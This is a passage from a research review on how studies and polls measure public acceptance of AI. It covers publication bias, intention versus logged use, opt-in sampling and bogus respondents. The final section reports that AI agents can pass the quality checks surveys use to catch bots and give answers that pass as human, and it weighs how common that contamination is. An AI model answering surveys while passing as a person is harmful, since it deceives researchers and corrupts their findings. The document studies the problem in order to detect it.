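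Growth in the number of studies is not itself a distortion, since millions of people began using a new technology and researchers had good reason to study it. But if most of the new studies use the same design, they also share its weaknesses. Lodge, Corrin and colleagues (2024), who edit an educational technology journal, report in *A step-by-step guide on how NOT to get published* that it received more than 1,300 submissions in two years, including many that used acceptance models to collect learners' opinions. They object to authors treating acceptance as proof that a technology helps students learn, not to collecting opinions.

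### Results that stay unpublished

Suppose that trust in AI and the intention to use it have a true correlation of 0.20, and that many teams each survey 150 people. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to be at least about 0.16 to be statistically significant. By chance, some teams will find a higher correlation than 0.20 and some a lower one, and about 69% will get a significant result. If only those teams publish, the average published correlation will be about 0.24, a fifth higher than the true one, even though no team has made a mistake.

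The size of the distortion depends on the true correlation:

| True correlation | Teams with a significant positive result | Average correlation among those teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 23% | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 69% | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Leaving out unpublished results can therefore make a weak link look twice as strong as it is, but it hardly affects a strong one. This problem cannot explain much of the 0.558 correlation between usefulness and intention that Santini and colleagues found. Weaker predictors are more vulnerable, such as perceived risk, whose pooled coefficient for intention is only −0.07 in *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI*.

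Acceptance surveys also have some protection against this bias because each one tests many hypotheses. Musyaffi and colleagues reported the two hypotheses that failed along with the 11 that were supported. A team with 11 supported hypotheses has no reason to abandon the article, so the failed ones are published too. An experiment that tests a single hypothesis is easier to leave unpublished if that hypothesis fails.

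Reviewers can bring the bias back when they combine studies. In *Systematic Literature Review on Technology Adoption*, Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2020) planned to pool up to 875 articles by averaging "all significant relationships". In the example above, that rule would turn 0.20 into 0.24 even if every team had published. Their conference paper described work in progress, so they may have changed the method later.

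### Paths chosen after seeing the data

Researchers can also choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Suppose a survey measures ten extra constructs, none of which is really related to the intention to use AI. Each still has a 5% chance of producing a significant link. If the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers then write the article as if they had predicted that link, readers will see a successful prediction without knowing about the tests that found nothing. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls this "postdiction" and warns that it leads to overconfidence and false positives.

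Acceptance models leave a lot of room for such choices. O'Dea and colleagues note that some versions of TAM include attitude and others don't, and that researchers keep adding factors to suit particular settings. Adding factors can be sensible, since privacy probably matters more to hospital patients than to people who use AI to write birthday cards. But the choice of model can change the conclusion. In the accounting study, ease of use was a strong predictor in basic TAM but not a significant one in the published model. Nothing suggests that Musyaffi and colleagues tried several models and picked one, but a less careful team could have done so and reported either result.

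A larger sample would not solve this. It would shrink the false links in the first example, but the two models of the students' answers would still give different coefficients with 15,000 students.

Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, found that most studies that extended UTAUT added only one or two predictors, apparently without a system. Most also left out some of the original predictors when testing the new ones, which makes the new ones look better than they are. If enjoyment overlaps with usefulness, for example, it will predict intention to use a technology well in a model that leaves usefulness out.

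### What tests for publication bias can detect

Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so if only significant results are published, small studies will show larger effects than big ones. If the true correlation were 0.20, published surveys of 50 people would average 0.36, those of 150 people 0.24, and those of 600 people 0.20. Most tests for publication bias look for this pattern.

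A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Without bias, large studies cluster near the average and small ones spread out evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty.

Egger's test fits a line to the same points, giving more weight to the precise studies:

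effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance, and is larger in small studies. If b is clearly different from zero, the funnel is lopsided. Trim-and-fill estimates how the missing studies would have changed the average. It removes the most extreme studies on one side until the funnel is symmetrical, finds the new centre, then puts the removed studies back along with an invented mirror image of each.

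*Assessing the robustness of meta-analytic results in information systems* (Kepes, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) found that most meta-analyses in the discipline did not check for publication bias, and that some common methods for detecting it are now considered inappropriate.

Santini and colleagues tested for publication bias. Egger's test was not significant for any of their six links between intention and another construct, though the p-value for ease of use seems to have been 0.053, just above the usual threshold. They also calculated the fail-safe number, which is the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the combined result non-significant, and it was above 7,000 for every link. They concluded that their results "rule out the possibility of publication bias".

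That conclusion is too strong, because Egger's test can miss bias when there are few studies, when the studies are all about the same size, or when their true effects differ widely. Santini and colleagues had between nine and 29 results for each link, and differences between studies accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Alotaibi also reported no sign of systematic bias for most links, but had only ten studies in total and only three for one link.

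The fail-safe number does not help much either, because it tests only whether the average effect is exactly zero, not whether it is overestimated. It also depends on the published correlations being sound. In the earlier example, an answering habit alone produced a correlation of 0.19 between two unrelated beliefs. If 30 surveys of 468 people each, the average sample size in Santini and colleagues' analysis, all found that spurious correlation, the fail-safe number would be about 5,700.

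More importantly, none of these methods can detect a bias that affects large and small studies equally. An answering habit adds about as much to the correlation in a survey of 5,000 people as in a survey of 100, so it shifts the whole funnel sideways but leaves it symmetrical. The same happens if most researchers leave out a construct that would weaken the link they are studying. A clean result is therefore some evidence that few small studies are missing, but almost no evidence that the questionnaires or the models are sound.

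Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, were more cautious about a similar result. They used AI agents to combine 420 papers on how well people perform tasks with AI, not on whether people accept it. They found a lopsided funnel plot for the benefit of working with AI compared with working alone. Trim-and-fill added no studies, but they wrote that this could not fully settle the concern about publication bias.

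### Novelty and the case for repeating TAM

Lodge and colleagues advise authors to state exactly what their article contributes, and warn against submitting work on questions that others have already studied thoroughly. This is reasonable advice from one journal with limited space, but if every journal follows it, the easiest way to publish another acceptance survey is to add a construct or choose a new product, and few researchers will repeat an earlier study unchanged.

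Blut and colleagues describe research on UTAUT as a "red ocean", a business term for a crowded market, because most articles make small additions to nearly the same set of constructs. They pooled 1,935 samples with 737,112 users, yet they argue that nobody has adequately replicated UTAUT, because most studies left out age, gender and the other characteristics on which its coefficients depend. One of the co-authors, Viswanath Venkatesh, led the creation of UTAUT, so he has an interest in the theory's future. They proposed a revised version with four more predictors, which is itself another extended model, though it is supported by far more data than a typical survey collects.

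However, the *Policies* of AIS Transactions on Replication Research, the discipline's replication journal, give "many aspects related to the Technology Acceptance Model" as an example of questions that have already received enough research for a scientific consensus. Its editors were most interested in influential articles that few people had tried to replicate.

Blut and colleagues and the editors could both be right, because researchers have repeated TAM's main links many times but have seldom tested the whole of UTAUT. The editors' position is sensible for another agree–disagree survey of students, but less convincing for a replication that uses a new kind of question or a record of actual use. The policy does encourage replications with different measures, and it accepts non-significant results if researchers also calculate how likely their study was to detect a real effect. Even so,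 researchers who read it would probably pick a topic other than TAM.

*AIS Transactions on Replication Research*, which published only replications, no longer accepts submissions. According to its *About This Journal* page, it launched in 2014 and merged with *Communications of the Association for Information Systems* in September 2025. Replications now go to a special department of *Communications*. The merger does not show that the discipline has given up on replication.

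### Preregistration, open data and retractions

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell predictions from explanations that came later. For an acceptance survey, the plan would need to include the items, every path in the model, the rule for dropping items and the sample size. This would prevent researchers from choosing paths after seeing the data, and it would make abandoned studies easier to find. Researchers could still preregister a bad questionnaire, such as one whose items on usefulness and intention mean almost the same thing.

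*Reproducibility* recommends that publishers of AI research require preregistration, which they currently do not. It also cites evidence that researchers who preregister experience more stress and take longer, but still recommend the practice. The extra time is a real drawback when the main appeal of a survey is its speed.

It is unclear how many acceptance surveys are preregistered or share their data. Bohlen and colleagues registered a plan for their experiment, as did Vaccaro and colleagues for their meta-analysis, but neither study was an acceptance survey. The replication journal had signed the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, which set standards for practices such as sharing data and analysis code. Signing shows that a journal supports the standards, but not how many of its articles meet them.

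In the one count available, Dahri and Al-Rahmi found one retracted article among the 302 records they exported for screening. This low rate is not very reassuring, because editors mostly retract articles for misconduct or serious error. They would hardly ever retract one because its authors had chosen a hypothesis late or left another study unpublished.

### Polls with a sponsor

Academic incentives mostly favour supported hypotheses, while the incentives of poll sponsors vary. A company that sells AI tools benefits from headlines about rapid adoption, but a consultancy may prefer headlines about a lack of trust that its services could fix. A trade body opposed to a new law would like to show that voters worry about losing jobs and investment, while a campaign group that supports the law would like to show that they worry about safety.

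Sponsors can get a useful result without falsifying anything. Suppose 49% of people support a policy. By chance, about a quarter of polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people will show a majority in favour. A sponsor who pays for four such polls and releases only the most favourable one has about a 69% chance of announcing a majority. Choosing the wording gives sponsors even more influence, and groups on opposite sides of the same AI bill have published polls with opposite results.

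Some incentives also encourage accuracy. Polling companies need a good reputation to win clients, and a business deciding whether to launch a product wants to know what customers really think. But since firms keep most of this research private, the polls they release are likely to be the ones that help them in public.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose who paid for a poll, how they found respondents and the exact wording of the questions. This lets readers judge whether a question was fair and whether the sample could represent the public. These disclosures do not show whether the sponsor paid for other polls and kept them private, or why it chose one question over another. Readers can learn more if the pollster publishes the full questionnaire in order, with the results for every question.

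A poll's sponsor is a reason to examine it closely, but not evidence that its result is wrong. A trade body that publishes its full questionnaire and all its results from a probability sample provides better evidence of public opinion than a university team that surveys its own students and reports only the statistically significant relationships.

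## Do people who say they will use AI go on to use it?

Most acceptance studies measure whether people intend to use a technology rather than whether they go on to use it. In *Technology acceptance*, Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007) reviewed research on the technology acceptance model (TAM) and found that most of it modelled intention and then related it to self-reported use. Kelly and colleagues found a similar reliance on self-reports in research on AI acceptance and called for studies of behaviour in natural settings.

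Intention is easier to measure than use. Researchers can ask about it in the same questionnaire as usefulness, without contacting people again or obtaining company records, and they can ask about products that do not exist yet. TAM also seems to justify measuring intention instead of use. In the model, attitude leads to intention and intention leads to use, so whatever raises intention should raise use too.

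But usefulness is more weakly linked to use than to intention. If usefulness affects use only through intention, its correlation with use is its correlation with intention multiplied by the correlation between intention and use. Santini and colleagues' pooled figure for the first is 0.558, and the 14-week study of 1989 found 0.63 for the second, based on self-reported use. The product is 0.35, so usefulness would explain about 12% of the variance in use, compared with 31% of the variance in intention.

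The name of a measure can obscure whether it records intention or use. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 13,000 responses from Americans and report what predicts "willingness to adopt" AI, which they measured with five items about future intentions. Other studies measure the intentions of people who already use AI. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) models the intentions of 229 students, of whom 90% had already used AI chatbots and 63% used them daily or weekly. For most of these students, an intention to use chatbots describes an existing habit. It may predict next month's use very well, but it reveals little about what would persuade someone who has never tried one.

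### Three measures and their errors

| Measure | Example | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | "I intend to use AI next month" | Plans change, obstacles appear, and people give the answer they think others expect |
| Self-reported use | "How often did you use AI last week?" | People forget, hide or exaggerate their use, and differ on what counts as AI |
| Logged use | Messages stored on a chatbot's servers | Logs miss other tools and accounts, and several people may share one account |

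People may overstate or understate their AI use when asked about it. In a survey of 2,037 working Americans for WalkMe, a software company, 28.3% admitted to pretending to know AI in a meeting and 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). People who pretend to know AI may overstate their use, while those who hide its role in their work may understate it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas says students are likely to under-report their use, while workers may over-report it if their employers want them to use AI.

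Imas and two colleagues surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. The university's Data Science Institute reports in *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* that about 60% said they used AI, while respondents put their peers' use at about 90%. Students may hide their own use, overestimate other people's, or both. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* instead describes the 90% as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. The two figures may then be consistent, because if 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it.

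Usage logs avoid the errors that memory and embarrassment cause in self-reports, but they cover only recorded use. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises an OpenAI study of 1.58 million messages that left out business accounts, so it missed much of the use that employers pay for. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) measures ChatGPT adoption from household browsing records, which would not include use at the office.

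### Checking answers against behaviour

In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?* (2010), Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues reviewed 79 studies that had measured use as well as TAM's beliefs or intentions. They found that intention was likely to correlate with use, but usefulness and ease of use were less likely to do so. This partly supports TAM's chain from beliefs to intention to use, in which intention is the step closest to use. But the review counted results instead of pooling effect sizes, so it does not show how strong the links are. It also accepted self-reports as a measure of use, and Sharma and colleagues showed that similar question formats can inflate such correlations.

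Self-reports are only a rough guide to behaviour. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, who pooled 106 comparisons of logged and self-reported use of digital media and found an average correlation of 0.38. Multiplying this by the 0.35 from the chain above gives a correlation of about 0.13 between usefulness and logged use. The calculation is crude, because it mixes technologies and assumes that the errors are unrelated, but the result is close to the 0.16 that Sharma and colleagues found in studies with computer records.

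There is less evidence specific to AI. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) surveyed 166 teachers in Sierra Leone and matched 122 of them to the logs of a chatbot they had been given. The teachers reported more AI use than the logs showed. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, but 40% of respondents in the final survey said they lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report using AI without that use being logged under their own name.

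Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the opposite direction in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked workers on Prolific whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there, and 11.3% said yes. They also ran a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true without saying which. Only some lists included the statement about AI, and the difference in the average count gives the share of people for whom it is true. This was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answer. But among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

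The samples differ, but not enough to explain the gap. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes. Embarrassment is probably not the main reason either, since the list experiment hid individual answers and barely changed the result. Forgetting is more plausible, because the donors had made an average of 1,747 submissions each and had used ChatGPT for only 1% of them.

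The logged figure may also be too high. Sehgal and colleagues used an AI model to decide which submissions had received AI help and checked it against human judgements of 100 submissions, far too few to detect a rare mistake. If the model wrongly flagged one submission in 2,000, a worker who made 1,747 submissions without AI would have a 58% chance of being counted as a user. Logs are therefore better for estimating how much people use AI than for deciding whether they have ever used it.

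Voncken (2025) reached a more favourable view of self-reports. In the thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT records and concluded that surveys give a workable signal of how much people use it. But Voncken compared groups and did not link individuals' answers to their records, so some people's overestimates could have cancelled out others' underestimates. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did link individuals, by matching users' answers to a pop-up survey with their accounts. That survey was mainly about whether people see ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and it cannot test whether people who intend to use AI go on to use it.

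Studies that follow use over time have a different limitation, because their logs record what people did but not what they had planned to do. Chen et al. (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 students had sent over a year, and found that students who used it for structured tasks were more likely to continue using it. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) has logs for 77,543 students at a distance-learning university, while the four earlier surveys it lists had between 210 and 5,894 respondents.

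No published study appears to follow individuals from a stated intention to use AI to their logged use. The closest equivalent is a US Census Bureau survey, described in *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), that regularly asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks and whether they intend to in the next six months. Comparing the share of firms that intend to use AI with the share using it six months later would show whether firms are too optimistic overall, but not whether the firms that planned to use AI were the ones that did, because the published figures are totals. Only about 16% of firms answer the AI questions.

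### Willingness to use is not approval

Even a perfect forecast of whether people will use an AI system would not show whether they approve of it. Mun and colleagues asked people both whether a system should be developed and whether they would use it, but did not publish how often one person's two answers differed. The published averages give only a range. For the AI telemarketer, 63% supported development and 46% were willing to use it, so at least 17% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions. For the five personal systems, such as a nutrition planner, 84% of answers favoured development and 76% favoured use, so between 8% and 40% of the pairs of answers differed.

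Across the five professional systems, the average share of respondents saying yes was 59% for both development and use. The two questions still measure different things, because the individual systems differ in opposite directions. More respondents would use an AI for IT support (89%) than supported its development (83%), while the reverse was true of the telemarketer. At least 6% of respondents would therefore use an IT support system that they thought should not be built.

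The wording and order of the questions probably affected these figures. Participants had to count themselves as users even if they would use a system "very infrequently". They also answered the question about development and explained their reasons in writing before the question about use, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent. Still, approval of developing the AI fell as the job it would do required more education, while willingness to use it did not.

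### Rising use and poor opinion in the United States

National figures show the same split. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed Americans in February 2026, and half used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 46% a quarter earlier, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. A four-point rise in a sample that large is very unlikely to be chance. Pew's June 2026 survey found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021. Most of the increase in concern therefore came before the latest rise in use, and the change over the past year is small enough to be chance.

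Requirements at work explain some of this. Omni Calculator, an online calculator company, found that 22% of workers have official AI tools they are expected to use, and 42% have approved tools that are optional. Even if all of the 22% used AI only because they had to, more than half of the workers in Gallup's 50% would be using it for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, based on a probability sample from March 2026, found that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it mainly for personal purposes, which no employer requires. But pressure can also be informal. A student who thinks 90% of classmates use AI may feel unable to avoid it.

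Another possibility is that the users and the worriers are different people. The 49% who used chatbots in Pew's February survey and the 40% who expected AI to harm society need not overlap. Mun and colleagues also found that people who used generative AI more often were more favourable both to developing AI systems and to using them. But this can be only part of the explanation, because the youngest adults were the most pessimistic in Pew's survey, and browsing records in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* show that households with younger heads were more likely to have used ChatGPT.

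The best-fitting explanation is that people judge AI's effects on themselves separately from its effects on society. Most workers who use AI find it makes them more productive, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*. When Mun and colleagues asked what would change people's minds about AI in professional roles, about half of the answers concerned effects on society, such as job losses. For personal systems, people more often mentioned whether the AI worked well. Testing this explanation properly would require asking the same people about their use and views several times as AI use spreads.

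### Forecasts of demand and signs of consent

A company that uses intention scores to forecast how many people will use a product can be badly wrong, even if people who intend to use it are more likely to do so. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people say they will use a new AI service. Half of them do, and so do 40 of the other 400. The correlation between intention and use is 0.41, which most researchers would consider respectable, but 34% of people use the service, compared with the 60% who said they would. To estimate how many people will use the service, the company needs to know what share of people followed through on similar products, or it can give a random group access and record what they do.

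The company also needs to know how much each person will use the service. The median teacher in Sierra Leone sent the chatbot three queries a month, while the top tenth sent at least 21. When use varies this much, the number of users would be a poor guide to revenue or computing costs, and few acceptance questionnaires measure how much people use a service.

Treating use as consent is a worse mistake. Kelly and colleagues point out that a bank's chatbot may present itself as human, so customers can use AI without knowing it. They also note that someone may object to Amazon on ethical grounds and still shop there. High usage is good evidence that people find a product worth using under the conditions they face, which may include an employer's instructions or the lack of a human alternative. To find out whether people think the product should exist, a company has to ask them, including people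 who don't use it but are affected by it, such as those an AI telemarketer would call.

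## Who answers these surveys, and are the answers written by people?

Most surveys of opinion on AI recruit respondents online, where people who do not use AI are harder to reach than those who do. These respondents are mainly volunteers. Some answer carelessly to collect a payment, and since ChatGPT appeared they have also been able to have a chatbot answer for them.

### Four ways of finding respondents

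| Sample | How people get into it | Main weakness for research on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A lecturer or department asks them | Similar ages and education, often one university |
| Crowdwork site | They sign up for small paid tasks and choose which to do | Experienced internet users |
| Commercial opt-in panel | They respond to an advert or e-mail that offers rewards for surveys | Some lie about who they are in order to qualify |
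| Random sample | Researchers draw addresses or phone numbers by chance and invite the people they reach | High cost, and most people decline |

Students are easy to survey. Musyaffi and colleagues got responses from nearly all the accounting students they surveyed, a far higher rate than national polls achieve. But a university class includes few retired people, and all of these students had already used AI. Such a sample may be good enough for a lecturer planning next year's course, but not for estimating how many adults trust AI.

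Crowdwork sites offer a wider mix of ages and jobs. The best known are Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch, a rival service, gave better answers than people on MTurk, people in a commercial panel or undergraduates. People who answer carefully aren't necessarily typical of the public, though. In September 2026, 32% of a Prolific sample told Sehgal and colleagues they used ChatGPT at least daily, while about a quarter of American adults in Pew's February survey used any chatbot that often. The comparison is rough because most of the Prolific sample lived in the United Kingdom.

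Commercial panels can differ greatly. EMI Research Solutions, which sells survey samples, reports that 55% of respondents from one panel used ChatGPT, compared with 26% from another. The company recommends blending several panels, which averages out their differences but cannot show which panel, if any, was close to the truth.

Pew Research Center draws its panel from a list of US home addresses and invites people by post (*Q&A*, 2026). It lets members answer by phone because some groups of Americans are reluctant to take surveys online. Without the phone option, the sample would probably miss some of the people least likely to use AI.

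Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three random panels with three opt-in sources. In mid-2021, the researchers put the same questions to 29,937 adults in all and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, including figures from government surveys. The random panels were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8 (Pew Research Center, 2023). Pew had an interest in the result because one of the random panels was its own. Nobody can run the same test on attitudes to AI, because there is no official figure for how many people trust it.

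### Why size does not cure selection

Suppose that 60% of the public use AI, and that 25% of users but only 5% of non-users are positive about its effect on society. An online panel recruits too many users, who make up 85% of its members:

truth = 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 5% = 17%

panel = 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 5% = 22%

Everyone in this example answers honestly, and the panel is still wrong by five points. The size of the error depends on two differences:

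error = (users' share of the panel − their share of the public) × (users' view − non-users' view)

Here that is 0.25 × 20 points = 5 points. The formula does not include the number of respondents. With 1,000 panel members, the margin of error from chance is about 2.6 points either way. With 10,000 it is only 0.8 points, so the company would report a range of 21.2% to 22.8% and be more confident in the wrong answer. A random sample of 500, if everyone invited took part, would typically be wrong by only about 1.3 points.

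In a paper on its own survey service, Google notes that Pew got essentially the same results from opt-in samples of 2,000 as from samples of 8,000.

The formula also shows that selection causes no error if users and non-users hold the same view, however lopsided the panel is, and little error if the panel has nearly the right share of users. *Digital Technologies and Sampling*, from the German research institute GESIS, compared two groups within one of the institute's panels in 2023. People recruited through Meta's platforms used ChatGPT slightly more than people from a national survey sample. But both groups had agreed to join the same panel, so both may have contained too many people who are comfortable with technology.

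### What weighting can repair

Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits for which researchers know the true figures. Pew Research Center (2026) gives each panel member a starting weight based on their chance of being recruited. It then adjusts the weights to match population figures, which corrects for people who refused to join or later dropped out. After each survey, it adjusts them again for the members who answered.

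Weighting works well when the traits that researchers adjust for are the ones that matter. Suppose half of the public in the example is under 50, and 80% of this half use AI, compared with 40% of the older half. In the panel, 75% of members are under 50. AI is used by 90% of these younger members and 70% of the older ones, which gives the 85% from before. Weighting the panel to the correct age mix lowers the share of AI users only from 85% to 80%, and the estimate from 22% to 21%. The weighted panel has the right proportion of older people, but too many of them use AI.

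Researchers could weight on AI use itself. Each user would count as 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 of a person and each non-user as 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 people, and the estimate would be exactly 17%. But this requires knowing that 60% of the public use AI. A researcher who believed the figure was 75% would get 20%. Estimates of AI use come from surveys too, and they vary with the sample and what people count as AI.

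The correction also works only if the non-users in the panel think like other non-users. People who earn money by answering questions online are unusual non-users. If 10% of non-users were positive instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be 19%. The corrected result is also less precise, because 150 people in a sample of 1,000 would have to represent 40% of the public.

The polling firm Langer Research Associates (2026) cites eight studies to show that statistically adjusting opt-in samples does not consistently make them more accurate. The US government's Administration for Children and Families (2024) warns in a brief that the assumptions needed to generalise from opt-in panels may be hard to justify.

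Random samples depend on weighting as well. Pew reported that 87% of the panel members invited to its February 2026 survey responded (5,119 of 5,854), but that the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random sampling no longer guarantees an accurate survey. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random and opt-in samples. They are right that 3% is a small and possibly unusual minority, and Pew accepts that poor weighting has made some random-sample election polls badly wrong. Still, AI use is probably less closely related to whether people open an invitation letter than to whether they click on an advert for paid surveys.

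Selection can also distort the links between attitudes. In the earlier example, finding chatbots useful and intending to use one were linked only through previous use. Half of the people had used a chatbot, and the correlation was 0.36. If 85% had used one, the correlation would be 0.22. Langer Research Associates cites several comparisons in which associations between variables differed between opt-in and random samples.

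### Careless and insincere answers

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). For *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its random panel five of the poll's questions, with the same wording, in January 2024. In each age group, 3% agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 20% of those under 30 in the opt-in poll.

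The two polls also had different results on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of adults under 30 said it should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

Pew's explanation is that the opt-in poll contained many "bogus respondents", who try to collect the reward with as little effort as possible. They tend to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the question. Many also claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers want such respondents and are less likely to screen them out. In a 2022 opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be adults under 30 told Pew that they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

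A minority of such respondents is enough to produce a false headline. If 17.5% of the supposed young adults agreed with everything, and 3% of the rest truly thought the Holocaust was a myth, the poll would show 20%. The question's wording cannot explain the gap, because Pew's own survey used the same words. Pew does criticise that wording, since agree–disagree formats encourage agreement and "is a myth" is ambiguous.

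Insincere answers distort estimates of rare views much more than estimates of common ones. Suppose that 10% of respondents agree with everything. If half of the public wants stricter rules for AI, the poll will show 55%. If 3% would accept an AI as head of government, it will show about 13%, more than four times the true figure. Surprising findings about small minorities, especially among the young, therefore need to be confirmed in a random sample before anyone relies on them.

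Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways of removing bogus respondents from a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in participants. The survey included four questions to which the honest answer is almost certainly no. Eighteen percent of participants answered yes to at least one, including 6% who said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented and 10% who said they had visited the International Space Station.

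Before any screening, 7% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions. Removing the people who failed the trap questions reduced this to 1%, and a commercial screening service reduced it to 2%. But the service would have rejected nearly half of the sample, probably including many honest people. Matching names to voter records raised the share to 12%, mainly because it removed honest people who did not want to give their address.

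Respondents who give the same answer to every question can distort studies of AI acceptance that use agree–disagree items, even if those studies report no percentages. Suppose genuine respondents' views on AI's usefulness are unrelated to their intention to use it, and both average 3 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. If 7% of the sample tick 5 for everything, the two measures will correlate at about 0.22, not far below Alotaibi's pooled 0.26 for teachers. If only 1% do so, the correlation will be 0.04.

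Weighting does not correct inaccurate answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual methods of making opt-in samples representative assume that the answers are accurate. Weighting can make the errors worse. If a sample has too few young people, it gives more influence to everyone who claims to be young, including those who are not.

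### Countries and groups that are missing

Online research depends heavily on participants from a few rich countries. In 2026, Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States, 54,000 in the United Kingdom and 13,000 in Canada, and Sehgal and colleagues recruited only from those three. Much of the evidence from poorer countries concerns education, such as the studies of Indonesian students and of teachers in Sierra Leone. We can learn little from it about farmers, shop workers or patients there.

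Results can differ by country. For example, the link between ease of use and intention to use AI differs between Chinese and other samples. A model based on American crowdworkers may therefore not hold in countries where nobody has tested it.

Older people are often underrepresented, even in the countries researchers study most. About 17% of Sehgal and colleagues' 2,500 survey participants were 55 or over, but this age group makes up more than a third of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Adults who are not online cannot join a crowdwork site, but a bank or a hospital may still use AI to make decisions about them. Surveys of the general population also rarely reach prisoners, although Baumann and colleagues asked Swiss residents about decisions that included whether to release prisoners.

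A good random sample of 1,000 people will include only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. That is too few to describe the group, since the margin of error is about 22 points either way. Opt-in panels are a cheap way to find more people who say they belong to the group, but some of them misstate who they are. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* notes in an appendix that errors for young and Hispanic adults in the 2021 opt-in samples were nearly twice as large as for adults in general. To study a small group properly, researchers usually have to pay for a larger random sample of that group.

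### Answers produced by AI

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that passed most of the quality checks researchers use to catch bots and careless people (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, PNAS, 2025). DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces his abstract, which says researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

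*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026), a review of the evidence, also concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional checks. Many of these checks test whether the respondent is paying attention, and AI models pass these more reliably than bored people do.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In a follow-up article, Westwood and Samuel Frederick (2026) argued that AI contamination of surveys is "real and substantial". Sehgal and colleagues cite Westwood and Frederick's estimate that AI help with 4.4% of responses could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. To shift a simple percentage that much, the AI answers would have to differ from the human ones by about 52 points, for example 72% agreement instead of 20%.

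Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work treats three different problems as one. People may use a chatbot for some answers, they may have an AI agent complete the whole survey, or, most seriously, agents may run panel accounts without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey. Panel companies also check devices, account histories and patterns across many surveys, and an agent would have to pass these checks for months.

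The critics also say that Westwood and Frederick apparently did not use the usual methods of preventing and detecting AI help, so the rate they reported is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They complain that Westwood withheld his code and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire or sampling procedure. Two of the five critics declare ties to Prolific, which sells access to respondents. Andrew Gordon works there, and David Rothschild used to advise it. PNAS rejected the critics' reply, and they published it as submitted.

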